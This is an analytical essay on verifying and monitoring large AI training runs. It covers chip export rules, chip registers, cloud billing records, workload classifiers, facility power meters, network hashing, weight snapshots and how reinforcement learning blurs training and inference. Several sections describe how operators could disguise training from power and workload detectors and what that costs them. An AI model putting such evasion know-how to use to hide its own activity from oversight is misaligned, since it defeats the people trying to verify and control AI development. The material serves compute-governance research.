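In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing a law on chip location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Chip Security Act in March by 42 votes to none. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

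The Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The bill leaves the choice of mechanism open, though newspapers often call it tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements, and ping-based checks. According to ZDNet Korea, the committee's version does not require companies to build location tracking into their chips, accepts some existing security practices, and lets the Commerce Secretary waive parts of the rules. If the department required only company statements, the law would add little to the paperwork that smugglers already falsify.

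Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits. An owner who knows when the inspector is coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound. Shavit's scheme uses random selection for the same reason.

Industry's main objection to the tracking requirements, that they may not be feasible, has become harder to sustain. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced it would make the tool compulsory for non-American "neoclouds", newer firms that specialise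 in renting out AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties.

So far, the system covers just over 100,000 GPUs, while SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone has 550,000. The Act applies to chips sent abroad, so it would not give a regulator information about clusters inside the United States. It would therefore be of little use to a Chinese government that wanted to check American compliance with a treaty.

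A second bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. The Senate has passed the bill, which at that point still needed a House vote. Paying informants may do more than better sensors to find the small sites that satellites miss.

### What a count leaves out

A chip can be where its owner says it is while a customer in another country uses it. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of the data-centre capacity in Johor, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. A location check there would not detect this use, because nobody has moved the chips.

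The Commerce Department began to address this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and some other countries (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). An operator may also need one before turning over its existing chips to such a customer. Enforcing the rule requires the cloud provider's customer records as well as the chip register. Ansari rates provider records as usable today, but each provider sees only its own customers, and a customer can split its work among several providers.

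The same number of chips can also do very different amounts of work. Well-run training typically uses 35% to 50% of a chip's peak speed, while poorly optimised work uses as little as 10% to 20%. At 40%, the 30,000 chips in the earlier example finish 10^26 FLOP in 96 days, but at 15% they need more than eight months. Chips spread over many buildings with slow connections are less useful for a large training run than the same chips in one cluster. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, but its larger, faster memory lets it generate text considerably faster.

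Nor does a count show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers.

### How early the warning comes

How much warning a chip purchase provides depends on how long delivery and installation take, which is still uncertain. To see why the size of the cluster matters, suppose delivery takes six months and installation takes two, and the developer then trains a model using 10^26 FLOP at the usual 40% efficiency.

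| Monitor learns of | Days until training ends, 30,000 H100s | Days until training ends, 300,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| The order | 336 | 250 |
| The delivery | 156 | 70 |
| The start of training | 96 | 10 |

With the larger cluster, a monitor who waits for training to begin has ten days of warning, while one who sees the chip order has more than eight months. Post-training would add some time to every figure. As clusters grow, a larger share of the warning time comes before training starts.

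Chip purchases give this long warning only once, however. After the cluster is finished, its owner can start another run the next day without buying anything, and a developer who rents existing chips may never appear in the sales records. The warning is also vague because most large orders lead to nothing a regulator would want to stop. An order is therefore better grounds for questioning the buyer than for intervening.

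Slow enforcement can also use up the time. At least five months passed between the first suspicion of Megaspeed and the inspection. In the example, a developer with 30,000 chips already installed would have finished the run in that time.

A complete chip register would let a monitor rule out some training runs. A company with 10,000 H100s and no other chips cannot perform 10^26 FLOP in less than about 116 days, even if every chip runs at peak speed throughout. This limit holds whatever the chips are doing, and the monitor can calculate it without access to code or data. It does not hold if the company has unregistered chips or rents more elsewhere.

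Chip acquisition is more of a bottleneck for frontier developers than for those reproducing last year's models. Frontier developers can hardly get the chips they need without dealing with a handful of suppliers, so new production is the right thing to watch. A register started now would cover most of the world's chips within a few years. The other developers can often use chips already in circulation. Finding these developers requires searching the existing stock, where records are poorest and small sites are hardest to find.

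## Large training runs

To learn whether a registered owner is training a large model, a monitor has to find out what the owner's chips are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into two jobs: checking that a developer's declared training took place as described, and making sure that nobody is doing undeclared training in known or hidden data centres. Most methods help with only one. For example, billing records may expose an undeclared run, but they can't show which data went into a declared one.

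### Cloud providers' records

The easiest evidence to obtain is what cloud providers already record: the chips and hours billed to each customer, how the network connects the chips, and how much power and bandwidth they use.

A provider can use these records to keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which the provider issues a warning when the total passes a set fraction of a regulatory threshold. The provider doesn't need to look at the customer's code or data. In the earlier example, a run of 10^26 FLOP took about 69 million chip-hours on H100s. If the warning comes at a quarter of that, a customer with 30,000 chips triggers it after 24 days, with 72 days of training left.

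But a customer who serves a popular chatbot from 30,000 chips accumulates chip-hours as quickly as one who trains a model. A provider can tell them apart with workload classification, in which software trained on usage data from known jobs labels new ones. The data include power use, network traffic, and how busy the chip's cores and memory are. According to Ansari, such classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures.

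If training runs are rare, even an accurate classifier's alarms can often be false. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which 50 are training runs, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will flag about 48 training runs and about 48 other jobs, so half the alarms are false. This is tolerable if an alarm only leads the provider to ask the customer a question, but it would be a poor basis for cutting off a customer's access.

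Classifiers do worse when customers try to mislead them. In April 2026 Ansari knew of no systematic test of this, but *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites one by Rahman and Tajdari, who used readings that a chip reports about itself once a second. They identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy on the hardest workloads fell to between 43% and 87% when the operator disguised them.

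Companies that own their data centres could report the same totals about themselves, but somebody would have to check the figures. Ansari notes that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to do this. The reporting rules in Executive Order 14110 showed that a government can administer such a system, but not that the reports would be accurate if a company had a reason to lie. A foreign government also has little reason to trust an American cloud company's reports about its American customers.

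### Power at the meter

An inspector who doesn't trust the operator can measure electricity use instead. A sensor clamped around a single GPU's power cables can detect training, but inspectors will rarely get that close to the hardware. Kimpson and colleagues therefore asked whether a single meter on a whole facility's power supply could detect it too.

Power use might distinguish a large training run from inference. In each training step, all the chips draw high power while they calculate and less while they exchange results. Thousands of chips do this together about once a second, so the power draw of the whole building rises and falls regularly. Inference has no such shared cycle, because customers' requests constantly join and leave the batch that a server is processing.

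The frequency of training steps drifts during a run. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating GPU or congested network link can slow the entire run for hours. A test that looks for a fixed frequency then loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that tracks a frequency as it changes.

They tested the tracker on simulated data-centre power. The main workload, either training or inference, accounted for 90% of peak power, and smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. Each simulated recording lasted five minutes. They set the alarm level so that 1% of the recordings with inference as the main workload would trigger it. At this level, the tracker detected at least 96% of the training runs that the operator did not try to hide, and all of them when there was little or moderate drift. By contrast, the better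 of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% of runs with no drift, 59% with slight drift and 23% with moderate drift.

The meter can be fairly simple, but it must take at least two readings a second (2 Hz) and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A meter that filters out fast changes before taking a reading would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the full range of training rhythms.

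Kimpson and colleagues then simulated operators who know how the detector works and try to evade it. They tested eight strategies at various strengths, for a total of 46 combinations. The tracker still detected at least 95% of runs in 43 of them. The most effective strategy they found, a variant of one of the eight, hid training in 73% of the five-minute recordings.

A real run lasts far longer than five minutes, however, so evidence accumulates. With a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run, the test caught 44% of the best-hidden runs within an hour, 75% within six hours, and 87% within a day. It would have missed nearly all of the remaining 13% however long the inspector watched.

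Hiding a training run also takes a lot of extra computation. With the most effective strategies, the model learns less from the same amount of work, although the chips run just as fast. Kimpson and colleagues tested this by training a language model with 30 million parameters on one GPU. The concealed runs needed 93% to 267% more compute than ordinary training to predict text equally well, and the best-hidden runs were at the lower end of that range. Careful tuning reduced the lowest figure from 93% to 81%. Kimpson and colleagues also cite measurements by Gargiulo and Kulp on a real H200, in which four ways of evading a different power sensor reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

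If the 93% also applied to a large run, the 96-day run in the example would take about 185 days on the same chips. To finish in 96 days, the developer would need nearly twice as many chips. Hiding a run from the power meter would therefore make it easier to detect by counting chips or chip-hours.

All the detection rates come from a simulation, which cannot show how real data centres behave. The simulated training load is based on published power measurements, but its original designers could compare it with real facilities only in general terms because operators keep detailed data private. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference load themselves and have not checked it against measurements, so the 1% false-alarm rate holds only if real inference loads resemble theirs.

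Servers that evaluate a model on a large batch of questions may repeat the same work in step, producing a rhythm much like that of training. Some scientific computing and the chips' own power-management system can produce a similar rhythm. The tracker would respond to any of these because it detects the rhythm but not its cause. It also cannot measure the size of a run, which matters in a data centre where small training runs are legal.

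The overhead of concealment is also uncertain. It was measured on a model with 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and nobody has repeated the measurement at frontier scale or tested every strategy an operator might invent. Kimpson and colleagues plan to put an external meter on a real multi-GPU training run, but they don't yet have the equipment. Until someone does this, a trial of their method is worth funding, but the method is a weak basis for accusing anyone.

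### Recording the network

Another source of evidence is the data that passes through a facility's cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes hashes of the traffic, which the inspector keeps while the operator keeps the data. A hash is a short code that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed the data.

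Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared work and checks that it produces the recorded output. The inspector learns the result without seeing the data. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records were misreported, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them, however many records there are.

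The design avoids a common problem in arms control, because neither side has to trust a processor that the other could have tampered with. Passive splitters in the optical cable let the operator see exactly what the inspector receives. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The secure facility is a separate project, and *Verification for International AI Governance* also depends on such a facility, a data centre that both sides have verified and that can run checks on confidential data.

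The device monitors a connection between the building and the outside, so, as Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge, it does not directly prevent a secret training run inside. It is meant to stop the operator from getting the results out unnoticed. An inspector would also have to watch the site physically to rule out other connections, and the operator would have to store all the recorded data for as long as the agreement requires.

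To detect the run while it is happening, a monitor would do better to look at traffic between the chips. The *Summary* (2026) of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, says that large-scale training needs very fast connections between groups of chips. Inspectors with temporary access to a data centre could record its power use and network activity during harmless work, then compare later readings with that record. An agreement could also limit the speed of these connections, which would make large runs difficult as well as conspicuous.

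Internal traffic, the data that chips in a cluster exchange, is harder to interpret than to record. According to Baker and colleagues, using it to prove that a cluster ran only the declared work is an open research problem.

### Shavit's weight snapshots

Shavit's chip directory is one part of a larger scheme that would connect individual chips to the training they took part in. It works as follows:

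1. At random moments, about once every ten days in his example, the chip's built-in software pauses its work and copies the model weights in its memory. A large model is spread over many chips, so each copy contains only part of it. The chip saves a hash of the copy, and the developer stores the copy itself.
2. The developer keeps a "training transcript" of every run. This contains the settings, the random seed, the training data in order, and full copies of the model at regular intervals.
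3. An inspector picks chips at random from the directory, checks them for tampering, and reads the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must supply a transcript of the run that produced those weights.
5. On a small cluster that both sides trust, the inspector's software repeats a few short segments of the run and checks that each ends close to the weights in the transcript.
6. If the transcript is genuine, the software can work out the total compute or examine the training data, and compare them with the rules.

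The snapshot acts as a fingerprint because each part of a large model contains millions or billions of numbers that depend on everything the model has processed so far. Shavit thinks it plausible, though not proven, that a developer would find it very hard to invent a different training history that leads to the same numbers. The inspector can still find the evidence weeks after the run, and if a developer refuses to supply a transcript, that is grounds for suspicion.

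The weakest part of Shavit's proposal is the test of the transcript, which he adapted from "proof-of-learning", a method for showing that someone really trained a model. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers later showed a cheat could pass the original test for less than the cost of honest training. Shavit's inspector faces a harder problem, because the developer knows the true history and might be willing to pay for twice the computation to hide it. Shavit leaves a secure test as an open question.

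Two features of the scheme help the inspectorate. The developer has to commit to a transcript without knowing which tests will follow, so the inspectorate can keep some of its methods secret. The inspectorate can also require developers to register a hash of their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know what weights the chip will record. Shavit notes that this requirement is hard to apply to some reinforcement learning, where the training data do not exist in advance.

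The most recent progress on the test is at a very small scale. Nguyen and colleagues had a trainer commit to a record after every pass through the data, and then repeated randomly chosen segments. Repeating the segments distinguished completely fabricated runs from honest ones, which none of the statistical tests they tried could do. The system rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs. Each submission's repeated segments took less than 1.5 seconds to check, but the largest model had only about 500,000 parameters, and a trillion-parameter model is two million times larger. The whole procedure also took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mainly because the verifier trained a reference model for comparison. Only the repeated segments would be practical at the frontier.

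Logging also faces practical obstacles. Climate scientists and others use the same chips, and Shavit knows of no easy way for a chip to detect when it is training a neural network. Until someone finds one, he would exempt a fraction of chips from logging. Many chips already in use also lack the necessary security hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that a related feature, which lets chips count their own operations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. If snapshots took as long and work began now, they would become widespread between 2032 and 2034.

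### How many chips to inspect

The number of inspections follows from the same formula as the search for missing chips. Suppose that a prohibited run occupies 2% of a company's chips and the inspector examines 150 at random. Each choice has a 98% chance of missing the run, so the chance of catching it at least once is:

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95

This assumes that the company can't predict which chips the inspector will choose, and that the inspector chooses at random from all of the company's chips, which requires a complete register. The 2% also depends on how many chips the inspector is sampling from. A run on 30,000 chips is 2% of a stock of 1.5 million, but only 0.15% of 20 million, roughly the world total in Epoch AI's data. An international inspector sampling from the world stock would need about 2,000 checks to reach the same 95%.

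The formula also assumes that every chip in the run holds evidence of it. If a chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, one used for 30 days has a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot, which lowers the probability of detecting the run only slightly, to 94%. In a five-day run, each chip's chance is just 39%, which would lower the probability of detection to 69% if the run still used 2% of the chips. But finishing the same job in five days takes six times as many chips, or 12% of the stock, and 150 samples then detect the run more than 99.9% of the time. Shavit also concludes that rushing a run does not help a developer avoid detection.

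A more serious assumption is that the inspector will recognise the evidence. If the transcript test failed at random, the inspector could compensate by sampling more chips. But a false transcript that passes the test may pass it for every chip in the run, in which case even 150 samples would not expose it. The 95% figure is the chance of picking a relevant chip and doesn't measure the quality of the test.

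Shavit calculated how many inspections would give a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end.

| Size of the run | Inspections a year, owner of 100,000 H100s | Inspections a year, world stock of 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Sampling therefore takes little effort for the largest runs but is impractical for small ones. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could cover runs of 10^25 FLOP worldwide, assuming a future stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit's assumed stock is equivalent to 30 million H100s, which is still more than Epoch AI's count for July 2026, so the estimate remains a reasonable guide to how many inspectors would be needed.

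### Avoiding a run, or hiding it

For now, developers need a large training run to build a frontier general-purpose model from scratch. How much of the model's ability comes from pretraining rather than the work that follows is a separate question.

Monitors also have good reason to act before training ends. Barnett points out that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on only a few. After training, a monitor therefore can no longer rely on cluster size to find the model. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a government could hardly prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Spreading training over many small sites would weaken monitoring during training. Barnett's possible responses are to cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, start monitoring at a smaller cluster size, ask internet providers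 to look for suspicious transfers, and have intelligence agencies search for such projects.

A regulator dealing with mostly honest companies can learn a great deal about large training runs from cloud records and mandatory reports, without new hardware, but two rival governments cannot yet rely on technical methods to monitor each other's runs. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent kinds of verification and think that any of them, fully developed, could work on its own. Three are technical: features built into chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around these until research has advanced substantially. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, which need less preparation but depend on people revealing information or lying unconvincingly.

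The analysis, a working paper based on published research and 18 expert interviews, had not gone through formal peer review. It covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, because the methods have margins of error.

A monitor that can account for a large cluster's computation to within 5% could still miss a large training run. If the cluster has 550,000 chips, like SpaceX's Colossus 2, and each does only the work of an H100 at 40% efficiency, the unexplained 5% comes to almost 3 × 10^25 FLOP a month, or 10^26 FLOP in three and a half months. As clusters grow, a monitor needs more precise instruments to rule out a run of the same size.

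### How long a run lasts

Estimates of how long frontier training runs last are imprecise. In 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that frontier development takes "multiple months", while Kimpson and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that a frontier training run lasts "days to months". The range is wide partly because the time depends on the cluster as well as the model. The table shows how many days of training would remain after a warning, assuming the run takes 10^26 FLOP and each chip matches an H100 running at 40% efficiency.

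| What alerts the monitor | 30,000 chips (96-day run) | 300,000 chips (10-day run) | 550,000 chips (5-day run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A power meter, after one day | 95 | 9 | 4 |
| A cloud provider, at a quarter of the chip-hours | 72 | 7 | 4 |
| A chip inspection, 30 days after the start | 66 | None | None |

Post-training and safety tests would add some time before anyone could use the model. But unless those steps take most of two months, a regulator who needs 60 days to decide has enough time only in the first column.

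The earliest warning is also the least informative. After one day, the run on 30,000 chips has completed about 1% of its computation and may look like the start of a much smaller project. To know that it will reach 10^26 FLOP, the monitor has to ask the developer and needs some way to check the answer.

Shavit's inspections have a different purpose. The standard inspections catch a run within a month of its end, and they guarantee detection only for runs at least twice the limit. That may be enough to deter a company that expects a penalty, but it is too late to stop the model from being built. Shavit suggests that a verifier who wants to intervene earlier could set the threshold at a fraction of the real limit and inspect chips continuously. This would mean more inspections and more questions for developers who never intended to cross the limit.

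Developers also use larger clusters to train larger models, so not every run gets shorter. A run of 10^27 FLOP on the 550,000 chips would take about 53 days. A monitor tracking the most advanced model in the world may therefore still have weeks or months of warning. But a monitor tracking a fixed amount of computation, such as 10^26 FLOP, has less time with every new generation of clusters, and on the largest ones may have to settle the terms of a run before it begins.

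## Post-training

For some models, post-training now takes more compute than pretraining, and a developer can start it from weights that another company has published. So far it has been treated only as a short delay between a large training run and a usable model.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

Supervised fine-tuning works much like pretraining on a small, carefully chosen dataset. The developer collects prompts with good answers, written by people or another model. The model learns to predict each token of the answer, so the 6 × N × D rule still applies.

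Post-training on a small dataset takes little compute. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on one billion tokens of examples takes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/500,000 of the 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example. At 40% efficiency, 64 H100s could finish this training in about two hours.

In distillation, the teacher model processes a large amount of text, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The student then trains to reproduce those probabilities, which tell it more than the single correct token would. Suppose that the teacher uses 300 billion parameters for each token, the student uses 30 billion, and the text is one trillion tokens long:

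Running the teacher: 2 × (3 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

Training the student: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP

Running the teacher takes over three times as much computation as training the student, and training the teacher may have taken 10^26 FLOP. Training the student can account for very little of the compute. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using 3% of the compute.

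### Reinforcement learning

In fine-tuning the examples exist before training starts. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model produces much of its own training data, in a loop that Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe as follows:

1. The software picks a batch of tasks, such as maths problems or bugs in a program.
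2. The current model makes several attempts at each task. These are the rollouts.
3. A checking program or a reward model scores each attempt.
4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely.
5. The new parameters go to the chips that generate rollouts, and the next batch begins.

A common method for the fourth step compares attempts at the same task. Each attempt's weight in the update is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1 and the rest score 0, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the attempts contribute nothing to the update, even though the chips used compute to generate them.

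For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2 × N FLOP and training on it takes 6 × N. If the algorithm uses every rollout once, generation therefore accounts for a quarter of the FLOP, but it usually takes most of the time. The model generates tokens one at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters from memory again for each one, so the limit is memory speed rather than arithmetic speed. During the update, the chip can process all the tokens of a rollout together.

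The share of each training step spent on generation depends mainly on how long the attempts are. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% on a workload with fairly short answers and 58% on one with longer reasoning. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a maths model when the limit was 16,000 tokens, and over 95% at 32,000 tokens or more. Attempts are getting longer. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says attempts by its Composer 2.5 model can span hundreds of thousands of tokens.

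RL therefore uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume that it achieves 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining and fine-tuning. The appendix to their article gives a lower range for RL, 1% to 10%. If updates run at 40% of peak speed but take only 15% of the time, the whole loop averages 8%, which is within both RL ranges.

### Telling rollouts from customer traffic

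Developers generate rollouts with the same software that serves customers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that an agreement restricting training but allowing inference needs a way to tell the two apart. Its dataset for testing detectors includes 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised as inference or as work unrelated to AI. But even a perfect detector would correctly label a cluster of chips generating rollouts as inference, so the monitor also needs to know what the output is for.

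Gholipour and colleagues stress that generating rollouts "is not ordinary serving", and the differences offer some clues. The chips receive new parameters after each update, get the same prompt several times, and have to return the probability of every token as well as the text. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another clue. Composer 2 sends each token through only a few of its specialised parts, or "experts", and the rollout software reports which ones it used so that the training software can use the same ones. A monitor could look for any of these clues in network traffic, but only with access to the contents or the operator's help. The operator could also encrypt the traffic or vary its timing.

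Updates are still ordinary training, so a monitor can look for the chips that perform them, but there may not be many. If an RL run uses 30,000 chips and spends 85% of its chip time generating rollouts, updates need only about 4,500 chips. A monitor who recognised only those chips would think the run was about 15% of its real size.

A power meter on the building might miss even these. Kimpson and colleagues included small training jobs in the simulated buildings they counted as doing inference. An RL run with 85% of its chips generating text could look much like one of these buildings, especially if the chips doing updates used little of the building's power. The detection rates for large training runs therefore may not hold for RL.

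Customers' sessions can also serve as rollouts. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using its coding model, turns their reactions into scores, updates the parameters and tests the result. The cycle takes about five hours. The update is the only separate training activity. If it used five billion tokens and the model had 32 billion active parameters, each update would take about 10^21 FLOP. A year of such updates would total less than 2% of 10^26 FLOP.

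The reported gains from this method are modest so far. In a test on Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often. But the method shows that a developer can train continuously on a service that is serving customers by any outside measure.

*Beyond Training* (2026) observes that existing compute governance instruments were designed for training. Ansari likewise warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for rules, and mentions that the proposed guarantee processors might prove that a chip had not performed certain operations. These processors are still at an early design stage, so for now a monitor's best sources of evidence about rollouts are the developer's records and the company that hosts the rollouts.

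### Spreading the work over several sites

Pretraining depends on fast links between chips, but rollouts are independent of one another, so a developer can generate them anywhere that has a copy of the model. *AuroraRL* (2026) proposes a system with one central training cluster and rollout chips across several cloud providers or regions.

The difficulty is sending out new parameters after each update. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) cites a run spread over distant sites in which a 62-gigabyte model took an average of 14 minutes to reach the rollout chips. Developers can avoid the wait by letting the chips continue with slightly old parameters, as the INTELLECT-2 project did, according to *Train High, Ship Low* (2026). They can also shorten it by sending only the parameters that have changed, which *AuroraRL* puts at about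 1% per step. At the speed of the 14-minute transfer, sending 1% of the model would take about eight seconds, plus some time to send the positions of the changed parameters.

Cursor did both for Composer 2, a model with just over a trillion parameters. Each update was a few gigabytes, compared with roughly a terabyte for the full weights of the largest open models. Fireworks AI, a hosting company, generated the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. These clusters downloaded the updates from ordinary cloud storage and needed no direct connection to the training cluster. The run used GPUs in three regions. Some supporting services failed during the run, a few completely, but training continued. A government that cut off one rollout site would therefore probably slow such a run without stopping it.

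Some kinds of RL are harder to distribute. *Laminar* (2025) argues for fast links because an ordinary network adds 10 to 20 seconds to every rollout. That delay matters for short tasks, but it would add only about 1% to 2% for a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, for which *SortedRL* (2026) gives a typical time of 15 to 20 minutes per round of rollouts. Distillation tolerates little delay when the teacher grades answers written by the student, because those answers must come from the current version of the student.

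Spreading the work across buildings helps a monitor in one way, because traffic that would otherwise stay inside a single cluster now crosses between buildings, where a network recorder of the kind Cankaya and colleagues propose could register it. If a building that supposedly only serves customers received new parameters every 20 minutes, its operator would have to explain why.

Rollouts for coding tasks also need many ordinary processors, because the model has to run programs. Cursor gives each rollout its own virtual computer and can manage hundreds of thousands of these in one cluster. A regulator who counts only AI chips would miss these processors. But their presence is weak evidence of training, because Cursor also uses the same system to run coding agents for its customers.

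### The growing share of compute

When lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining took 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Post-training now uses about as much compute as pretraining for at least some models.

| Model | Year | Post-training compute relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 2024 | Probably less than a tenth | Epoch AI's estimate, for reasoning training only |
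| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2025 | About a fifth | Epoch AI's figure, for RL only |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 2025 | Roughly equal | A report cited by Ord, for RL only |
| Cursor's Composer 1.5 | 2026 | More than equal | Cursor's statement |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 2026 | Up to 5.7 times | Calculated from Cursor's statement |

Ord's outside estimate puts the post-training of Grok 4 at about 10^26 FLOP, so this stage alone reached the size at which Executive Order 14110 required a report. Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it scaled up RL by a factor of 20 on the same base model as Composer 1, and that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining.

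For Composer 2.5, Cursor says 85% of the compute went into "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The remaining 15% went into the base model, which gives the ratio of 5.7. But some of the 85% may be closer to pretraining. Before RL, Cursor trained Composer 2 to predict the next token of a large dataset of mostly code, a step it calls continued pretraining. A rule that applied only to post-training would have to specify whether this step counts.

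Cursor's ratios are also weak evidence about companies that train their own largest models. Cursor started from a base model whose training compute was already fixed, so every extra day of RL raised post-training's share of the total. It is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, and has not said how it will divide that compute between the stages.

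The shift could not have continued at its early pace. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. While RL uses a small share of a company's chips, the company can expand it that quickly by moving chips from other work. Once RL uses as many chips as pretraining, the company needs to acquire more chips to keep expanding it.

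### How long post-training takes

If post-training takes a tenth of the compute in the 10^26 FLOP example and runs equally efficiently, it lasts about 10 days on the same 30,000 chips, or 96 days on 3,000 chips. The table compares this with RL at 10% of peak speed, which is within the range given in Denain and Wu's main text.

| Run | 3,000 H100s | 30,000 H100s | 300,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
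| 10^25 FLOP at 40% of peak speed | 96 days | 10 days | 1 day |
| 10^25 FLOP at 10% of peak speed | 386 days | 39 days | 4 days |
| 10^26 FLOP at 10% of peak speed | More than 10 years | 386 days | 39 days |

An RL run therefore uses more chip-hours per FLOP than pretraining does. At 10% efficiency, 10^25 FLOP takes about 28 million chip-hours, or 40% of what the 10^26 FLOP pretraining run needed. A cloud provider that issued a warning after a quarter of the pretraining run's chip-hours would flag the RL run on day 24 of 39, while a rule that counts FLOP might never apply to it. The chip-hour threshold only works if the developer does all the work with one provider, or if the providers combine their records.

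The last column of the table may be too optimistic for the developer. In the simplest form of RL, each round's update has to wait for the longest attempt in the batch, and adding chips does little to speed up a single attempt. *SortedRL* gives a figure of 15 to 20 minutes a round, so 1,000 rounds would take 10 to 14 days regardless of cluster size. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 8,000 rounds, although there is no evidence that each one took that long. Developers can reduce the wait by starting new attempts before the old ones finish, but RL is still harder to speed up than pretraining, which gives a monitor some protection against very large clusters.

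Few post-training durations are documented. Cursor's five-hour cycle covers a small update to a finished model, including data collection and testing. Cursor's release dates give a rougher idea of how long larger projects take. Composer 2 came out 38 days after Composer 1.5, and Composer 2.5 followed 60 days later. Cursor may have started work on each model before releasing the previous one, so these intervals don't measure how long each model took to train.

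Ord describes an example from outside language models: AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. It kept improving for 40 days, but after only 36 hours it was already better than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

### Starting from published weights

A developer who downloads a base model does no pretraining for a monitor to detect, so the times in the table are all the warning the monitor gets.

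Cursor built Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which it chose after comparing several base models. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor continued the pretraining and then applied RL. The final model scored 61.3% on Cursor's coding benchmark, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. A monitor of large pretraining runs might have recorded Moonshot's run, but that record would have contained nothing to connect it to Cursor.

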